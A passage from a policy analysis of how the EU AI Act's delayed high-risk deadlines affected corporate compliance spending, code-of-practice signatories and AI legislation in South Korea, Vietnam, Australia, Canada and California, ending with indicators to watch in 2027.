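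Companies also have different thresholds. If being unprepared would cost a company only 15, it prepares only when *p* is above about 0.67, so the first delay is enough to stop it. If a company's customers want evidence of good testing whatever the law requires, and that evidence is worth 4 to the company, preparing costs it a net 6. Its threshold is then 0.24, so it keeps preparing even after the second delay. Across an industry, some companies should therefore stop preparing after each delay while others continue.

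Lower spending does not prove that companies doubt the rule will take effect. A company that needs a year to prepare, and is certain that the rule will apply in December 2027, can reasonably wait until late 2026 to start. Its spending would fall after the delay and recover as the new date approached.

### What surveys show about preparation

Many employers were unprepared for the AI Act before anyone proposed a delay. The employment law firm Littler (2025), which represents management, surveyed more than 400 lawyers, human resources staff and executives across Europe while the deadline was still August 2026. Only 18% considered their organisations very prepared, and 20% considered them not at all prepared, the same share as in 2024. The first published delay therefore cannot explain most of the lack of preparation that later surveys found.

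Littler (2026) repeated the survey in August and September 2026, just after the delay became law. Of nearly 500 respondents, 93% had taken at least one step to prepare, according to Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook*. But no single step had been taken by a majority, and only a quarter had made anyone in the organisation responsible for compliance. 94% were using AI in human resources or employment law, areas that include hiring, which the Act treats as high-risk. The published figures for the two years measure different things, so they don't show whether preparation rose or fell.

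Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm, reported in April that 78% of the organisations it had assessed had taken no meaningful steps. The firm sells compliance advice and assessed its own clients, so this is weak evidence about companies in general. The 78% figure is compatible with Littler's 93%, since a single staff training session counts as a step but may not be a meaningful one.

The most direct evidence of an effect comes from January 2026, when *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the proposed delay was already slowing investment in compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. The article also cites experts who thought companies might be better off preparing anyway, because early movers gain an advantage. The slowdown began seven months before the delay became law, so companies were reacting to what they expected the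 EU to do.

Whether this slowdown was a loss is debatable. *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, by the German industry association Bitkom, welcomed the delay because it gave companies more legal certainty, and said that less duplicate testing and paperwork would free resources for innovation. The law firm Lewis Silkin described the proposal as "calibration, not capitulation". If most companies hear that from their lawyers, they should be only slightly less confident that the rules will eventually apply.

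Customers can keep pressing AI vendors to comply when the regulator does not. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many vendors outside the EU may get their first serious question about the Act in a customer's questionnaire. A bank that renews a contract for three years in 2026 will still be using the product when the high-risk duties begin, so it has reason to ask for evidence now. Sharma runs a company in this business and does not measure how often this happens. Something similar is happening with the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content, which mostly took effect on time. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that the law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies using other firms' AI to ask how their suppliers mark its output.

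### Who signed the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models had less reason to wait, because the EU did not delay their duties. The code of practice for these models is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| Position in August 2025 | Companies |
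|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers |

The first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had 26 companies (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only part of the code and accused the rest of "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had still not signed by January 2026, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

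These companies signed or refused more than three months before the Commission proposed the delay, so the delay cannot have caused their choices. Signatories also had a practical motive, since they expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A company that expects no fines gains nothing from a reduction, so this motive depends on the AI Office enforcing the Act.

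Signatories' later actions are more informative. On 31 July 2026, four days after the delay took effect, OpenAI had just set out how its safety and transparency work fits the code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine model developers two days later. 高 reported that in August the first list of signatories to a separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI. Many organisations therefore still thought it worthwhile to commit to EU rules after the delay, at least to rules whose dates had barely moved.

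### Do developers follow the code outside Europe?

A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if it tests the model for dangerous abilities before release, users in Brazil benefit as much as users in Belgium. A separate European version would be expensive, for the "early forking" reason Siegmann and Anderljung gave. The safety chapter therefore has a good chance of spreading through companies. The copyright chapter is less likely to spread this way, because a developer can handle complaints from European rights holders without offering the same procedure elsewhere.

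But a developer that keeps testing its models worldwide may be following EU rules, its own earlier policy, or American state law, so the practice alone does not show that the EU caused it. Anthropic published its first policy for managing severe risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, all before the code existed. The experts who drafted the code drew on such policies.

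Some companies have kept products out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred individuals and companies based in the EU from directly using the models' image-processing abilities. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the EU until February 2025. Both decisions came before the delay and before the duties on general-purpose models applied. Meta's earlier complaints about releasing such models in Europe concerned data protection at least as much as the AI Act. Postponing the rules on hiring software gives neither company much reason to change its plans.

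### Most governments had decided before the delay

The table compares each government's main decision with the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025.

| Country | Features shared with the AI Act | Main decision | Before or after the proposal | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Duties for "high-impact" uses, labels on AI output, extra duties for the largest models | Passed December 2024, in force 22 January 2026 | Passed before, in force after | Growth and public trust |
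| Japan | Almost none | Passed May 2025 | Before | Making Japan an easy place to develop and use AI |
| Vietnam | Risk classes, banned practices, checks on high-risk systems | Passed 10 December 2025, in force 1 March 2026 | After | Managing risk while building a domestic industry |
| Brazil | Risk classes, banned practices, impact assessments | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 | Before | Protecting rights while encouraging innovation |
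| Canada | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Bill lapsed January 2025; the new government did not revive it | Before | More emphasis on economic benefits |
| United Kingdom | None; the planned bill concerned only the most powerful models | Postponed in early 2025 | Before | More time to consult, and growth |
| Australia | Binding requirements for high-risk uses | Dropped 2 December 2025 | After | Existing laws can deal with most harms |
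| Kazakhstan | Risk classes, banned practices | Signed 17 November 2025, in force January 2026 | Two days before | Becoming a digital economy |

South Korea is the best test of whether a trade competitor relaxes its AI rules when the EU does. Its law covers many of the same uses as the EU's, including hiring, lending and medical devices, but it bans no practices outright, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government kept its starting date after the Commission proposed to delay Europe's, so Korean companies had duties for high-impact AI almost two years before European companies did.

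Korea's science ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year of its AI rules, so that companies could adjust. The ministry had announced a grace period in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed its delay, and confirmed the length about a week before the proposal, so European hesitation did not start the plan. Korean officials knew by then that Brussels was considering a delay, which may have made the grace period easier to defend.

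Vietnam's National Assembly still passed its AI law three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay. An early draft had four risk classes, with unacceptable risk at the top, as in the EU. The final law has three and lists forbidden conduct separately, which changes the structure more than the substance. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. The EU's exemption for existing systems is more generous because it has no fixed end date for most of them.

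Australia's government is the one most likely to have been influenced by the delay. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its national AI plan of December 2025, published 13 days after the EU proposed the delay, relied on existing laws and a new safety institute instead. A plan of that kind takes longer than 13 days to write. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended in August 2025 that it pause the guardrails, and ministers had been talking about productivity for months. The EU's proposal could have removed a last argument for the guardrails, that Australia would fall behind Europe without them, without being the reason the government abandoned them.

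Canada's case shows that a country can give up a rule without a European retreat or an American threat. Its AI bill lapsed when Parliament closed in January 2025 after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. In June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation, and that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. Even if the EU had kept every deadline, a middle-sized country could reasonably doubt that its own law would achieve much if the two leading AI powers were not bound by it.

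Other governments' decisions varied. India published guidelines on 5 November 2025 that relied on existing law. Taiwan passed a law of general principles on 23 December, which tells ministries to develop a risk classification. Colorado, whose 2024 law also regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, postponed that law in August 2025, three months before the EU proposed delaying the AI Act. So governments were having second thoughts about this kind of law before the Commission did, and the EU may have been following a trend as much as setting one.

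### American pressure on AI laws

On 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal, Trump told leaders of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the first remark with "globalist" in place of "robust".

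The wording matters because an objection to "robust" regulation would cover the national laws of several countries in the room, including South Korea and Vietnam, while an objection to "globalist" regulation would cover mainly treaties and international bodies. American officials had opposed those before. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global control of AI. Either way, the reports mention no particular law or penalty, so the objection was much vaguer than the threats over digital taxes.

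The United States argues that broad international rules would hold it back in its race with China. Trump also acknowledged the risks of AI in Shenzhen, saying it has "some bad elements" that need careful management. His host, Xi Jinping, called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A government that wanted to regulate AI could therefore find a powerful supporter other than the EU, although it might doubt how much outside scrutiny China would accept.

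The US has put more specific pressure on the EU than on the countries that borrowed from the EU's AI law. In August 2025, the US accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice, Bertuzzi reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules, according to CEPA. By contrast, in technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea in September and October 2025, the US and its partners promised to cooperate on "pro-innovation" AI policy, a term broad enough to cover almost any law.

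The United States could use chip licences to put strong pressure on other countries. In the days before Trump's speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to get American licences before they supply certain customers with advanced chips. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China and is unrelated to those countries' AI laws. But countries whose data centres need these licences have a reason to avoid annoying Washington, and Trump had already linked chip exports to digital rules in August 2025.

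Dependence on the American market does not consistently predict which countries passed AI laws, as it should if American pressure were the explanation. Vietnam sends the United States about 30% of its goods exports and South Korea is also heavily exposed, yet both now have an AI law in force. Australia dropped its plan even though it is far less exposed. Two countries do fit the pattern: Canada, the most dependent of all, dropped its bill, and Kazakhstan, which sells the United States very little, passed one.

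The United Kingdom is the most likely exception. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration, though the government said it still intended to legislate. That was nine months before the Commission's proposal, so any foreign influence on the delay came from Washington rather than from a European retreat.

The contrast with platform laws, where Korea's competition chief openly cited trade talks, probably reflects how much each kind of law could hurt American companies. A Korean fine of $20,000 is no threat to Google, but a ban on favouring its own services could be. Washington may have left these AI laws alone because they cost American companies little. If so, their survival is weak evidence of what would happen to a strict one.

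European governments are still looking for partners. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the initiative (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. By late November, Brussels was hoping for a global deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Other countries evidently still accept Europe as a partner after the delay, though joining a monitoring body commits them to far less than copying the AI Act would.

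### California and international standards

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, a month after the Commission's proposal.

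These laws cover much of the same ground as the safety chapter of the EU's code. If the AI Office stopped enforcing that chapter, California would still require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish safety frameworks. Their continued compliance would then look like a lasting Brussels effect, even though California law was the cause. The American laws are also at risk because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

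Since October 2025, California's regulations on employment discrimination have expressly covered automated decisions, and an employer's testing for bias can count in its defence. An American company that sells hiring software therefore has a reason to test it at home 26 months before the AI Act requires testing in Europe. The EU's delay could make California the place where the industry first works out what counts as adequate testing.

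AI rules can also spread through international technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and companies can have an auditor certify that they follow it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies a legal defence if they followed either document and met certain other conditions. Buyers in any country can ask suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect.

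These standards would not fully substitute for the European ones. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers how a company organises itself, while the AI Act covers whether a particular product is safe and respects people's rights. A company could hold the ISO certificate and still sell a hiring tool that the Act would not allow. If international standards fill the gap left by the delay, AI rules may continue to spread but be less strict.

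### What would count as an effect

The Commission proposed the delay just over a year ago, and the delay took effect a little over four months ago. Few governments could write, debate and pass a new AI law in 12 months, and Brazil's bill has been in Congress since 2023. Most of the laws that have appeared since the Commission's proposal were already in preparation before it. More evidence will come on several dates in 2027.

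| When | What to watch | What would suggest that the EU's delay mattered |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Spending by companies with duties due in December | It stays low even where technical standards are ready |
| From late January 2027 | The end of Korea's minimum grace period for fines | The ministry extends it and cites the EU's new dates |
| March and September 2027 | Vietnam's deadlines for existing systems | Vietnam moves them to match the EU's |
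| When Brazil's lower house votes | The high-risk part of the bill | Deputies delay or remove it and cite Europe |
| After December 2027 | Hiring and credit software sold outside the EU | Companies sell a tested version in Europe and an untested one elsewhere |

As the Korean grace period shows, officials' explanations for a delay need to be checked against the dates of their decisions. A minister who wants to postpone an unpopular law for purely domestic reasons can still cite Europe as a precedent. There would be stronger evidence of European influence if several governments that faced no American threat, and had no earlier doubts of their own, changed their dates within months of each other.

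For companies, the most useful comparison is between the duties the EU delayed and those it did not. If spending on high-risk systems stays low through 2027 while model developers keep to the code, companies are judging each deadline separately. If signatories also start to leave the code while the AI Office is still enforcing it, they have probably begun to doubt the rest of the Act.
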